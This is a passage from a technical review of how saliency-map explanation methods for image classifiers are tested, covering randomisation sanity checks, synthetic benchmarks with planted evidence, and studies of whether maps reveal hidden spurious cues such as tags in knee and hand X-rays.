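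In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured how much of the similarity comes from the multiplier (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) by computing Integrated Gradients on an Inception network with and without it. Without the multiplier, the maps looked random after the top three layers were randomised, and the SSIM was about half as high. They recommend that users compare both versions.

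The effect was much weaker in text. The experimenters trained BERT, a language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences, and both versions changed when its weights were randomised. BERT represents each word fragment as a list of numbers, and the experimenters summed the scores across that list, so positive and negative scores probably cancelled. Conclusions about Integrated Gradients on photographs therefore don't apply to text.

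The drawback of omitting the multiplier is that the scores no longer add up to the change in the model's output. Omitting it also changes what the map measures, as in the earlier example of the photograph filled by a lake.

### Whether the task causes the failure

Yona and Greenfeld argue that the choice of images can make a good method fail a randomisation test. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network should use the digit, so a faithful map highlights it. A random network may also respond to the digit, because it is the only structure in the image, and a faithful map would then highlight it too. The two maps would match, so comparing them can't show whether the saliency method is faithful. ImageNet photographs may have a similar problem, since many show one centred object.

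In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, a common cause that distorts a comparison. It determines both what the trained network has learned and which images the experimenters use. Yona and Greenfeld therefore propose to average the difference between maps over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x),

where S(x; M) is the map for image x and network M, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of task t given the image. Adebayo and colleagues had in effect included only natural tasks, such as naming the digit.

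Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which a trained and a random network should have different maps. In the simplest task, they deleted half of the digit from some MNIST images and trained a network to detect the deletion. The Guided Backpropagation map for this network differed clearly from the map for a random network on an intact digit.

Their other tasks put more than one object in the image:

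- Some MNIST images had an added rectangle or an empty circle. One network learned to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, each with an accuracy of 0.99.
- Pairs of small ImageNet pictures combined an object from one group of five classes, such as an espresso, with a distractor from another group, such as a baboon. The label was always the class from the first group. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on these pairs reached an accuracy of about 0.77.

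In the examples Yona and Greenfeld show, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label. For the paired pictures, the maps from a random network and from a network without the fine-tuning highlighted both objects. Both methods therefore passed the test, which gave Yona and Greenfeld no reason to prefer the gradient.

This does not necessarily contradict Nie and colleagues, who made a different comparison. Yona and Greenfeld compared networks that had learned different tasks, while Nie and colleagues compared different labels within one network. Training on the paired pictures may have taught the convolutional layers to filter out baboons, and a Guided Backpropagation map could show that. If a network kept information about both the bird and the lake until its last layers, the map might look the same whichever of them determined the label.

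The objection weakens the original evidence against Guided Backpropagation and refutes the broad claim that the method's maps never depend on what a network has learned. But it doesn't explain why the map hardly changes when the user asks about a different class, so the method is still unsuitable for finding out why a network chose one label over another. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should debug a model with a method that is independent of it. They object that, with carefully chosen tasks, so many methods may pass the test that it no longer distinguishes between them.

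### What random top layers leave in place

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, question how much a faithful map should change when layers are randomised. Partway through cascading randomisation, the network is g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact lower layers and g is the random layers above them. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, no version of g can respond to it either, so a faithful map must give that pixel a low score both before and after randomisation.

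They illustrated this by randomising VGG16 above its twelfth layer. In the LRP maps, uniform areas such as grass and the surface of a lake had low scores both before and after randomisation, and facial features and the outline of a fish remained visible. A smooth lake can score low partly because the lower layers respond weakly to smooth surfaces, so a low score does not by itself show that the model ignores that part of the background.

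Strong signals tend to survive as well. Binder and colleagues compare two groups of inputs to a unit with random weights, where every input in the first group is at least K times as large as any in the second. They bound the chance that the weaker group contributes more in total, given that the stronger group's contribution is positive:

P = 1/2 − (1/π) × arctan(K / √(nₛ/nₗ)),

where nₛ and nₗ are the numbers of weak and strong inputs. For groups of equal size and K = 10, the chance is about 3%. A region that strongly activates the last intact layer will therefore probably still dominate the output, although the output itself has become meaningless.

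The theorem concerns a single unit. Binder and colleagues need a further property to extend the result from activations to maps, and they prove that property for gradient times input, Shapley values and one version of LRP. For Guided Backpropagation, they only observe that the maps behave as the theorem would suggest.

Networks such as ResNet have another source of stability in their skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, many of the 1,000 class scores remained correlated with their old values. The randomisation had changed the network less than the test assumes, so a faithful map should have changed less too.

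These arguments undermine the idea that the best map is the one that changes most, but they don't justify a map that hardly changes. They are least useful for defending a map that stays recognisable when the whole network is randomised, because the network then has no learned lower layers that could keep the map similar.

### Why noisy maps rank well

Similarity scores also reward noise. For two small windows A and B of the maps, SSIM is

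[(2μₐμᵦ + C₁) / (μₐ² + μᵦ² + C₁)] × [(2σₐᵦ + C₂) / (σₐ² + σᵦ² + C₂)],

where the μ's are the mean scores, the σ²'s the variances, σₐᵦ the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ small constants. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the covariance isn't negative, the lowest expected score belongs to maps with zero covariance. Random noise meets this condition perfectly.

Suppose two maps have equal means, both variances are 0.04 and C₂ is 0.0009. Their SSIM is 0.51 if their covariance is 0.02, and 0.01 if they are unrelated noise patterns. If a low score means success, noise does better than a map that has kept some of the structure the network also kept. Rank correlation and mean squared error have the same bias. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so the gradient's good results could come partly from noise and partly from sensitivity to the weights, and how much comes from each can't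 be told from the score.

Binder and colleagues compared these rankings with a pixel-removal test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each photograph with blurred copies and recorded how far each network's output fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation had done worse than all three under randomisation.

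Zimmermann and Loho found a similar order on VGG16. On their pixel-removal score, where higher is better, Guided Backpropagation scored 2.302, Integrated Gradients 1.851 and a random map 1.585. However, they picked a favourable layer for Guided Backpropagation and computed Integrated Gradients only at the input.

Pixel-removal tests also have weaknesses. Sixt and colleagues cite an experiment that retrained the network after removing pixels, in which Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients were equally bad and both worse than random. In a photograph with one main object, a method can also do well by finding that object whatever the label. Guided Backpropagation may therefore be good at locating pixels that matter to the network but useless for explaining why it chose one label over another. Binder and colleagues, five of whom also co-authored the original paper on LRP, acknowledge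 that removal tests use implausible images, but they see an advantage in testing the network that people actually use.

Their conclusion is narrower than the title of their paper might suggest. They accept that changing a model's parameters should change its explanations, and recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether it does. Their objection invalidates rankings based on similarity scores and makes it much harder to call a moderate score a failure, but a clear failure still counts as one.

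### Repairs and continued use

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two changes to the parameter test. Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test") uses sampling to reduce the influence of noise. Efficient MPRT reinterprets the test so that it no longer needs a biased similarity measure. An earlier version, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), reported that these variants made the test more reliable. Two of the four researchers, Weber and Lapuschkin, had also worked on the critique by Binder and colleagues, and the changes address the objections about noise and similarity scores raised there. Neither change is designed to remove the confounding by task that Yona and Greenfeld described, so a better score on single-object photographs would still need to be checked on images with several objects.

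The original procedure remains in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier called HiT, randomising the layers from the top and measuring the rank correlation between maps with their signs removed. The maps changed a great deal. Noise can explain a low correlation, but removing the signs can't do so alone, because it tends to make maps look more alike. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey still gave Guided Backpropagation as their example of a "sanity-check failure". The method's insensitivity to the label in intact networks supports that description better than the original comparison with random networks does.

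## Benchmarks with planted objects and known evidence

Randomisation tests can show that a saliency map depends on the network, but not that it highlights the right pixels. Checking that requires knowing which parts of the image the network used. A hand-drawn outline of the object doesn't provide this information, because it only records where the object is.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dataset that shows some bird species only in front of trees. Segmenting the birds doesn't produce the correct saliency map, because the network may also be using the trees. Asking people to rate the maps doesn't help either, because their ratings measure how plausible the maps look.

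Several research groups have therefore built images in which they choose which pixels carry information about the label. They know what a network could have learned from these images, but they still have to test its behaviour to find out what it learned.

### Objects pasted into scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) cut objects out of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with marked objects, and pasted them into scenes from MiniPlaces. Their benchmark, BAM, has ten kinds of object (such as dogs and backpacks), ten kinds of scene (such as bedrooms and bamboo forests) and 1,000 images of each combination. The objects are a third to half the size of the scene and appear at random positions. Yang and Kim left out scenes that already contained any of the ten kinds of object.

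Every object appears equally often in every scene, so neither predicts the other. Each image has an object label and a scene label. Yang and Kim used the same images to train one ResNet-50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene. They then removed either the object or the scene from the test images and measured accuracy again.

| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
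| Object in scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. The accuracies therefore show, without a saliency map, that each network needs only the part of the image it was trained to name.

In a second experiment, Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks. For the first, they pasted a dog into every bamboo forest and into no other scene, so the dog alone identified the label. Each later network was trained with dogs in one more kind of scene, until all ten kinds contained dogs and the dog was uninformative. They expected the dog to matter less at each step. Removing it from the bamboo forests lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points for the first six networks, but by no more than 2 points for the last four. Reliance on the dog thus dropped suddenly after the sixth network, which nobody could have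 predicted from the design of the images alone.

### Comparing two networks on the same image

To score a method, Yang and Kim scale each map to values from 0 to 1 and average them over a region c, such as the dog. This gives g(f, x) for network f and image x. G(f) is the average of g(f, x) over the images that the network classifies correctly. The model contrast score is

MCS = G(f₁) − G(f₂),

where f₁ is the network that relies more on the region. If a method gives the dog 0.6 for the object network and 0.2 for the scene network, its score is 0.4. A method that gives the dog 0.8 both times scores zero, even though both its maps would agree well with an outline of the dog.

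A high value on the dog in a single map may come only from its crisp edges or bright pixels. Both networks receive the same image, so the influence of edges and brightness should largely cancel out in the difference. The comparison also makes it unnecessary to decide how much attribution a distracting dog should receive. Yang and Kim point out that if a low value were the only requirement, a method that always returned zeros would look perfect.

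Both networks also work well, so the comparison resembles the one a user worried about backgrounds has to make. But it only shows that a method's maps differ between the two networks in the right direction. Either map could still be wrong elsewhere in the image.

Yang and Kim's other two scores use one network and two versions of an image.

- The input dependence rate (IDR) uses the scene network. It is the share of images in which the region gets less attribution with the object pasted in than with the original scene visible: g(f, with object) < g(f, without object). Random regions score about 50%.
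- The input independence rate (IIR) uses a patch δ that looks like a dog but has almost no effect on the class scores. Yang and Kim find it by gradually adjusting the pixels of a dog. The IIR is the share of images for which |g(f, x + δ) − g(f, x)| / g(f, x) is below 10%.

Grad-CAM had the highest contrast score of all the saliency maps. Only TCAV did better, and it scores whole concepts such as "dog" instead of pixels. In the series of ten networks, Grad-CAM's values for the dog also closely followed the measured drops in accuracy. Guided Backpropagation always showed the dog's edges and barely changed.

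The gradient had a low contrast score, but it and Grad-CAM were the best methods on both of the other scores. Most of the remaining methods, in over 80% of images, gave the useless dog patch much more attribution than the scene it covered. Yang and Kim suspect that Integrated Gradients and gradient times input do this because they multiply by the image. A user who mainly wants to avoid false alarms might therefore choose the gradient, but it would be a poor choice for telling two networks apart.

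### Evidence that changes position

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduced a simpler dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image consists of two blocks, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The null block contains a square pattern of lines unrelated to the label. The signal block is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest. Both blocks have edges, so an edge detector would not pick out the digit.

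The networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. When Shah and colleagues set every pixel of the null block to zero, almost no predictions changed. Yet the gradient maps for both a ResNet-18 and a small fully connected network highlighted both blocks.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image also highlights places where other images contain the evidence. (It differs from mask leakage, in which the shape or position of a removed region reveals the label.) To test the explanation, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit is always at the top. The gradient maps of ordinary networks then highlighted the top block and suppressed the bottom one.

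A network with two inputs shows how this can happen. Suppose its score is S = x₁ + x₂, and every image has the evidence, +1 or −1, in one input and 0 in the other. For the image (1, 0), the whole score comes from the first input, but the gradient is (1, 1). The gradient is correct, since evidence in the second input would change the score just as much, but the user can't tell from it which input produced this image's score.

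Shah and colleagues prove a similar result for a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer. The image has d blocks, and the evidence is always in one of the first d/2. If the noise is small enough, some solution that maximizes the margin between the classes has a gradient that is equally large in all of the first d/2 blocks and zero in the others. They don't prove that training always reaches such a solution, but in an experiment, a trained network with ten inputs and 10,000 hidden units did behave this way.

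When networks were trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the image, their saliency maps highlighted only the digit. The leakage therefore depends on the network as well as the method. Shah and colleagues do not establish why this kind of training reduces it.

The same thing could happen with backgrounds. If birds appear in all parts of the frame in the training photographs, the network has to detect birds anywhere in the frame. A gradient map might then highlight the lake because a bird could have been there, and a user could easily mistake this for reliance on the background.

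### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) generated all the images in *FunnyBirds* by computer. The 50 invented species share one body but have different combinations of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The 50,000 training images and 500 test images have random objects in the background and vary in lighting and viewpoint.

The program can draw the same bird without its beak, so removing a part leaves no hole in the image. The training images also include birds with missing parts. If such a bird could belong to several species, its label divides the probability equally among them. A drop in the score is therefore unlikely to come merely from the image looking unfamiliar. Sundararajan and colleagues had raised that objection to tests that alter images.

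Hesse and colleagues remove one part at a time and treat the drop in the class score as the part's true importance. They acknowledge that this assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately. If a network can recognise a species by either its beak or its tail, removing only one doesn't change the score, so both parts get an importance of zero even though removing both would make the network fail.

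Their correctness score for a saliency map is

SD = 1/2 + (average ρ)/2,

where ρ is the rank correlation between the attributions of the five parts and the measured drops. A score of 0.5 therefore means no relation. Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and method, and correctness was a weakness of all of them.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) reports correctness scores of 0.54 for RISE (an occlusion method that covers random areas), 0.56 for Grad-CAM and 0.64 for its own method, the best of the six tested. If it uses the original formula for correctness, 0.64 corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.28, and Grad-CAM's score to 0.12.

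FunnyBirds also tests whether a map depends on the label being explained, which Guided Backpropagation maps hardly do. The experimenters choose two other species, each of which shares a different pair of parts with the bird in the image. Each species' map should give that species' pair more attribution than the other species' map does. Random maps would pass half the time. Elisha and colleagues report scores of 0.68 for Grad-CAM and 0.92 for their own method, so the methods they tested did better on this test than at ranking the parts.

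A network that responds to the whole image would make a map that highlights everything look good. To detect such networks, Hesse and colleagues measure background independence:

BI = (background objects whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5%) / (all background objects).

With a class score of 10, an object worth 0.4 counts as unimportant and one worth 0.6 as important. The measure can miss small effects that add up. Ten objects worth 0.4 each would all count as unimportant, although together they might account for 4 of the 10 points. An object also counts as unimportant if removing it raises the score. The measure ignores the rest of the background.

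In FunnyBirds, Integrated Gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any network, while Grad-CAM tended to miss parts. This is almost the opposite of BAM's result. The size of the evidence may explain part of the difference, since BAM's objects are large and a beak is small compared with Grad-CAM's coarse grid. The FunnyBirds ranking also varied between networks, so a method that does best on one benchmark isn't necessarily the best choice elsewhere.

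### Shapes on "Where's Waldo?" backgrounds

Domeniconi and colleagues wanted to evaluate the metrics that researchers use when they have no ground truth. They focused on class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM. Each image shows a circle, square or triangle, either filled or empty, which makes six classes. The shape's colour, size, rotation and position are random, and some shapes are very small. The backgrounds are crowded scenes from the "Where's Waldo?" picture books. All six classes have the same distribution of backgrounds, and no test background appears in the training set. The shape's pixels are the ground truth.

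The experimenters trained four networks and applied ten saliency methods to each. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are proportional, to measure how well each map matched the shape. They then checked which metrics gave high scores to the maps that matched well.

One popular metric, Average Drop, measures how much the network's confidence falls when only the highlighted areas remain visible. A map that highlights everything gets a perfect score. Domeniconi and colleagues propose a metric called ARCC:

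ARCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/ROAD).

Coherency measures how similar the map stays when the method is rerun on only the highlighted areas. Complexity is the share of the image that the map highlights. ROAD compares the network's confidence after the least important pixels are disturbed with its confidence after the most important ones are. The score that combines them is a harmonic mean, so one low term reduces it sharply. For example, terms of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.25, whereas their ordinary average is 0.63.

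ARCC agreed best with the ground truth on the shapes, and Average Drop agreed worst. On FunnyBirds, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well.

However, empty and filled circles differ inside the outline, where an empty circle contains only background, so that area is useful for telling the two classes apart. If the ground truth covers only the outline, a saliency map that correctly shows a network using the interior would lose points.

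### Watermarks that may or may not matter

In a well-known example from 2019, an LRP map highlighted a photographer's watermark in an image from a horse-or-car classification task. The watermark was more common in one class, so LRP seemed to have exposed a shortcut. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether saliency methods would highlight such a watermark even if it were not a shortcut.

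They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and added a pale, translucent logo to some of them. In the confounded set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the logo. In the balanced set, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, and in a third set no images had it. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each set, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

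The table shows how well the networks separated cats from dogs. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Training set | Confounded test | Balanced test | No-watermark test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

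The networks trained on the confounded set did much worse once the logo no longer indicated the class, so they had learned to use the logo as a shortcut. The networks trained on the balanced set did about equally well on all three tests.

Clark and colleagues then computed maps for every test photograph with and without the logo. They used Integrated Gradients, Deconvolution, two versions of LRP, and Gradient SHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients. For each map they calculated

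RIW = (average importance of the logo's pixels) / (average importance of all pixels),

ignoring the signs of the scores. RIW was about 2 with the logo and about 1 without it, however the network had been trained. Across all three training sets, the presence of the logo explained 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method. Whether the training set was confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%.

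The second percentage is low partly because it comes from images with and without the logo combined, and the logo accounts for most of the variation. But the choice between the two training sets explains only roughly 5% to 10% of the remaining variation. Someone who saw the logo highlighted in one of these maps could hardly have told whether the network had learned the shortcut.

A simple edge filter also gave the logo extra weight. To separate the effects of edges and brightness, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding so that bright pixels had low values, then trained new networks. The photographs still contained the same information, and the networks classified them about as well as before. But Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the logo's area less importance when the logo was present. Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. These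 methods evidently respond strongly to pixel values.

A second experiment changed the brightness of entire photographs of animals and vehicles. Confounded networks again learned the shortcut, and their AUROC fell from 0.968 to 0.643 on balanced images. Every method except Deconvolution assigned more importance to the lightness channel when photographs were brighter, regardless of what the networks had learned.

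Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps depend mainly on what stands out in the image and are largely independent of the model. The claim of independence seems too strong. The networks that had never seen the logo in training scored 0.898 on clean photographs but only 0.847 on the confounded test set. The logo must have affected their output, so a faithful map could reasonably highlight it. Clark and colleagues also left out the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, the two methods that gave the fewest false alarms in BAM, and they ignored the signs of the map values, which can hide a map's dependence on the network. Their comparison between the confounded and balanced networks is more convincing, because these networks clearly behaved differently but their maps were nearly the same.

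### Uninformative does not mean unused

All these benchmarks include, in at least some of their images, something that carries no information about the label. BAM shows that even a well-trained network may not ignore it completely. Its scenes carry no information about the objects, but the object network's accuracy rose from 91.1% to 93.1% when grey replaced the scenes. The scenes must have changed the network's answer for at least 2% of the images.

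An uninformative background can even be essential. Clark and colleagues discuss suppressors, which are features that carry no information about the label on their own but help a model remove noise from other features. Suppose the colour of a bird is y = 1 for one species and −1 for the other, and the light adds n = 3 or −3 to the whole photograph. The network receives the foreground f = y + n and the background b = n, and its score is f − b, which always equals y.

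| Species y | Light n | Foreground f | Background b | Score f − b | Score with b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| −1 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −1 | −4 |

The background alone predicts the species no better than chance, because both kinds of light are equally common for both species. But the network is always right with the background and wrong half the time without it. Under the earlier distinction, there is no background signal, but the network relies on the background and needs it. A map that highlighted the background would therefore be faithful, although a benchmark that scored maps against the bird's outline would count it as an error.

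A network can also respond to the background without needing it, like model B in the earlier example, and accuracy alone can't rule this out. The benchmarks differ in how thoroughly they check for it.

| Benchmark | Behavioural check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| BAM | Remove the object or the scene and measure accuracy | Changes in the score that leave the answer the same |
| BlockMNIST | Set the null block to zero and compare predictions | Small changes in the score, and the effect of putting a digit there |
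| FunnyBirds | Remove each background object and measure the class score | Small effects that add up, and the rest of the background |
| Waldo shapes | Measure accuracy on new backgrounds (about 99%) | Any use of the background that still gives the right answer |
| Watermarks | Change how often the logo appears in each class | How much the logo changes the score for a single image |

The check on the Waldo shapes is the weakest. Domeniconi and colleagues take the 99% accuracy as a sign that the shape, not the background, determines the answer. The accuracy does show that the networks had not memorised particular backgrounds, but a network with the score f − b would also pass this check. They could have tested their assumption by placing the same shape on several backgrounds and measuring how much the class score changed.

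### From synthetic images to photographs

Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too, but they don't claim that a method that does well on BAM will be correct on real photographs. A failure is therefore more informative than a success, especially when the planted evidence is easy to see. Clark and colleagues warn that conspicuous evidence, such as an artificial lesion in a medical image, can make a method look better than it is, so they recommend evidence that blends into its surroundings. BlockMNIST and the Waldo shapes partly meet this standard, because BlockMNIST's null block also has edges and the Waldo backgrounds are full of them.

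Hesse and colleagues also tried real photographs as backgrounds and more realistic textures, and their results hardly changed, apparently because the networks learned to ignore the additions. This is some evidence that the results carry over to more realistic images. But the new backgrounds were presumably no more informative than the original ones, so this is weak evidence about photographs in which a lake in the background predicts the bird. Hesse and colleagues recommend using their benchmark together with tests on natural images.

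Shah and colleagues ran such a test by training new networks on only the pixels that the gradient ranked highest, or only those it ranked lowest. With ResNets on two photo datasets, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the lowest-ranked pixels gave better accuracy whenever fewer than 40% of the pixels were kept. This fits the failure on BlockMNIST, but it doesn't establish that feature leakage was the cause, because a new network may use different pixels from the original one.

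Domeniconi and colleagues relied more directly on their synthetic results. They chose ARCC because it worked on the shapes, then used it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs to evaluate RefineCAM, their method for combining maps from several layers. For one variant of Grad-CAM, RefineCAM raised the score from 0.37 to 0.51 with a ResNet-18 but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 with a vision transformer. Nobody knows the correct maps for these photographs, so the scores are informative only if ARCC works as well on them as it did on the shapes. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset lacks the variety of natural scenes and plan to add more kinds of objects and partly hidden objects.

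## Tests with background cues hidden from the user

Unlike researchers who plant a cue in a dataset, a developer checking a finished classifier usually doesn't know whether it uses a shortcut, let alone which one. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanations can reveal a cue that their user doesn't already suspect. In its example, an engineer receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays but, unknown to her, relies on a hospital's text tag in the corner of the image. An explanation could fail her by not drawing attention to the tag or, if the network ignored the tag, by highlighting it anyway.

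### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

The experimenters trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50 to sort X-rays of children's hands into five age groups, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. The artificial cue they added to images was a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur applied only to the background. In the training images, each cue indicated a single class, such as the pre-puberty group.

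To check which networks used the cue, Adebayo and colleagues measured their behaviour with what they call the spurious score:

spurious score = P(answer is class j with the cue | answer was not class j without it),

where j is the class that the cue indicated in training. If adding the tag to 100 hand X-rays from other predicted groups changes 90 of the answers to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. They counted a network as reliant if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and every class. This establishes reliance without using a saliency map. However, it leaves out networks with scores in between, and shortcuts in real networks may often be of this weaker kind.

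They then compared saliency maps using SSIM, the similarity measure from the randomisation tests. As a rough guide, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The "true" map for a reliant network highlights the cue and nothing else. There were four comparisons:

- **Known cue (K-SSD):** the reliant network's map for an image with the cue, compared with the true map. A high score means the map shows the cue.
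- **Cause for concern (CCM):** the reliant network's map compared with the normal network's map, for an image without the cue. This represents a user who has no images that contain the cue. A high score means the map gives that user no reason to be suspicious.
- **False alarm (FAM):** the same comparison between the two networks, for an image with the cue.
- **False alarm against the true map (FAM-GT):** the normal network's map for an image with the cue, compared with the reliant network's true map. A high score means the map highlights a cue that the network ignores.

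### Missed cues and false alarms

The table shows the results for the tag. In each cell, the first number is the K-SSD score for networks that relied on the tag, and the second is the FAM-GT score for networks that did not.

| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
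| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

Someone who knew about the tag would find it in most of these maps, but the maps for normal networks highlighted it almost as much. For the dog photographs, the gradient map even matched the tag better when the network did not use it. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted would therefore learn little about whether her network used it. Clark and colleagues later found much the same with watermarks.

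The absolute scores are hard to interpret. The true map is empty except for the tag, so some of the similarity may come from large areas where both maps are nearly empty. The difference between the two numbers in a cell is more informative, because much of this effect should cancel out. By that measure, Guided Backpropagation did better than its results in randomisation tests would suggest. This fits Yona and Greenfeld's finding that its maps can differ between networks that have learned different tasks.

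For images without the tag, the CCM score was 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.32 to 0.42 for the other three methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the four would alert a user to an unknown tag. This is convincing for Guided Backpropagation, but scores of 0.32 to 0.42 mean only weak similarity on the paper's own scale, so the other methods' maps did change. The change may be noise, which Binder and colleagues showed can lower SSIM. Checking this would require knowing how similar the maps of two normal networks are. Even a real difference would not help the engineer much, because she has only one network and nothing to compare it with.

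The blurred background was harder to detect. K-SSD scores fell to between 0.13 and 0.35, so the maps did not match the blurred area even when the experimenters knew where it was. FAM scores were still 0.33 to 0.73, but here they don't indicate false alarms. The two networks' maps can look alike because neither highlights the cue.

The evidence on blur is less secure than that on the tag. An appendix to the paper reports what appears to be the K-SSD comparison for blurred hand X-rays, with scores of 0.49 to 0.92 instead of 0.13 to 0.21. There is still reason to expect blur to be difficult, because a saliency map shows where the important pixels are but not which of their properties matters. A map that correctly highlighted the whole background would look the same whether the network used the blur, the colour or the objects in it.

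### Concepts, training images and a user study

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that do not produce saliency maps. One of these, TCAV, measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept, which the user defines by collecting example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the experimenters tested for them explicitly, and it produced fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, but it had difficulty with the blur. When the experimenters tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, they found no significant difference between reliant and normal networks. A user who doesn't think to test for a tag would therefore probably not discover it.

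A program that proposes its own concepts might avoid this problem. The experimenters tried the segmentation step of ACE, which divides images into regions to use as concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

The other approach uses influence functions to rank the training images by how much each one affected the network's error on a test image. If the test image has a tag, a reliant network's top-ranked images tend to have tags as well. But the user has to choose a test image with a tag and notice what the top-ranked images have in common. The share of top-ranked images from the test image's class, a common measure of quality, was higher for reliant networks, so it could give a user false confidence.

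In a user study, 200 people decided whether to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. The experimenters warned a randomly chosen group, but not the others, about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median rating on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Reliant network, no warning | Reliant network, warning |
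|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the group with both a warning and TCAV rejected the reliant network. Adebayo and colleagues therefore regard all the methods as ineffective for users who don't know about the cue. The medians are slightly more favourable. Without a warning, participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the reliant network a median of 3 and the normal network a 4, while those who saw no explanation gave the reliant network a 4. The maps seem to have created some doubt, but not enough for a rejection. But a one-point difference is weak evidence. Among people who had a warning but no explanation, the reliant network even got a higher median than the normal one.

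### How a map can suggest the right experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues' students did better. Nearly all of them named the snow after seeing the LIME maps, although nobody had told them about it. But the conditions were favourable, because snow is easy to see, it appeared in photographs they examined, and almost half of the students had suspected it before seeing any maps.

Adebayo and colleagues give similar advice. A saliency map can help confirm reliance on a visible cue if the image contains the cue and the map explains the class that the cue indicates. They assume that the user already has a particular cue in mind, which may be too strict. If the engineer's test images came from the same source as the training images, the tag would appear in every image of the class it indicates. The maps for those images would probably highlight the tag, and she might notice it without suspecting it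 beforehand. The CCM score represents a harder case, such as checking a network with images from a different hospital.

The risk of a false alarm is high, so the engineer should treat a highlighted tag as a hypothesis. She can test it by adding the tag to X-rays that don't have one and counting how many answers change, which is what the spurious score measures. If almost none change, the map was misleading. If most change, she has found the shortcut, and the map's faithfulness no longer matters. This procedure works only for cues that somebody thinks to test, so a map that highlights nothing unusual doesn't show that the network has no shortcuts.

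### An agent that searches by experiment

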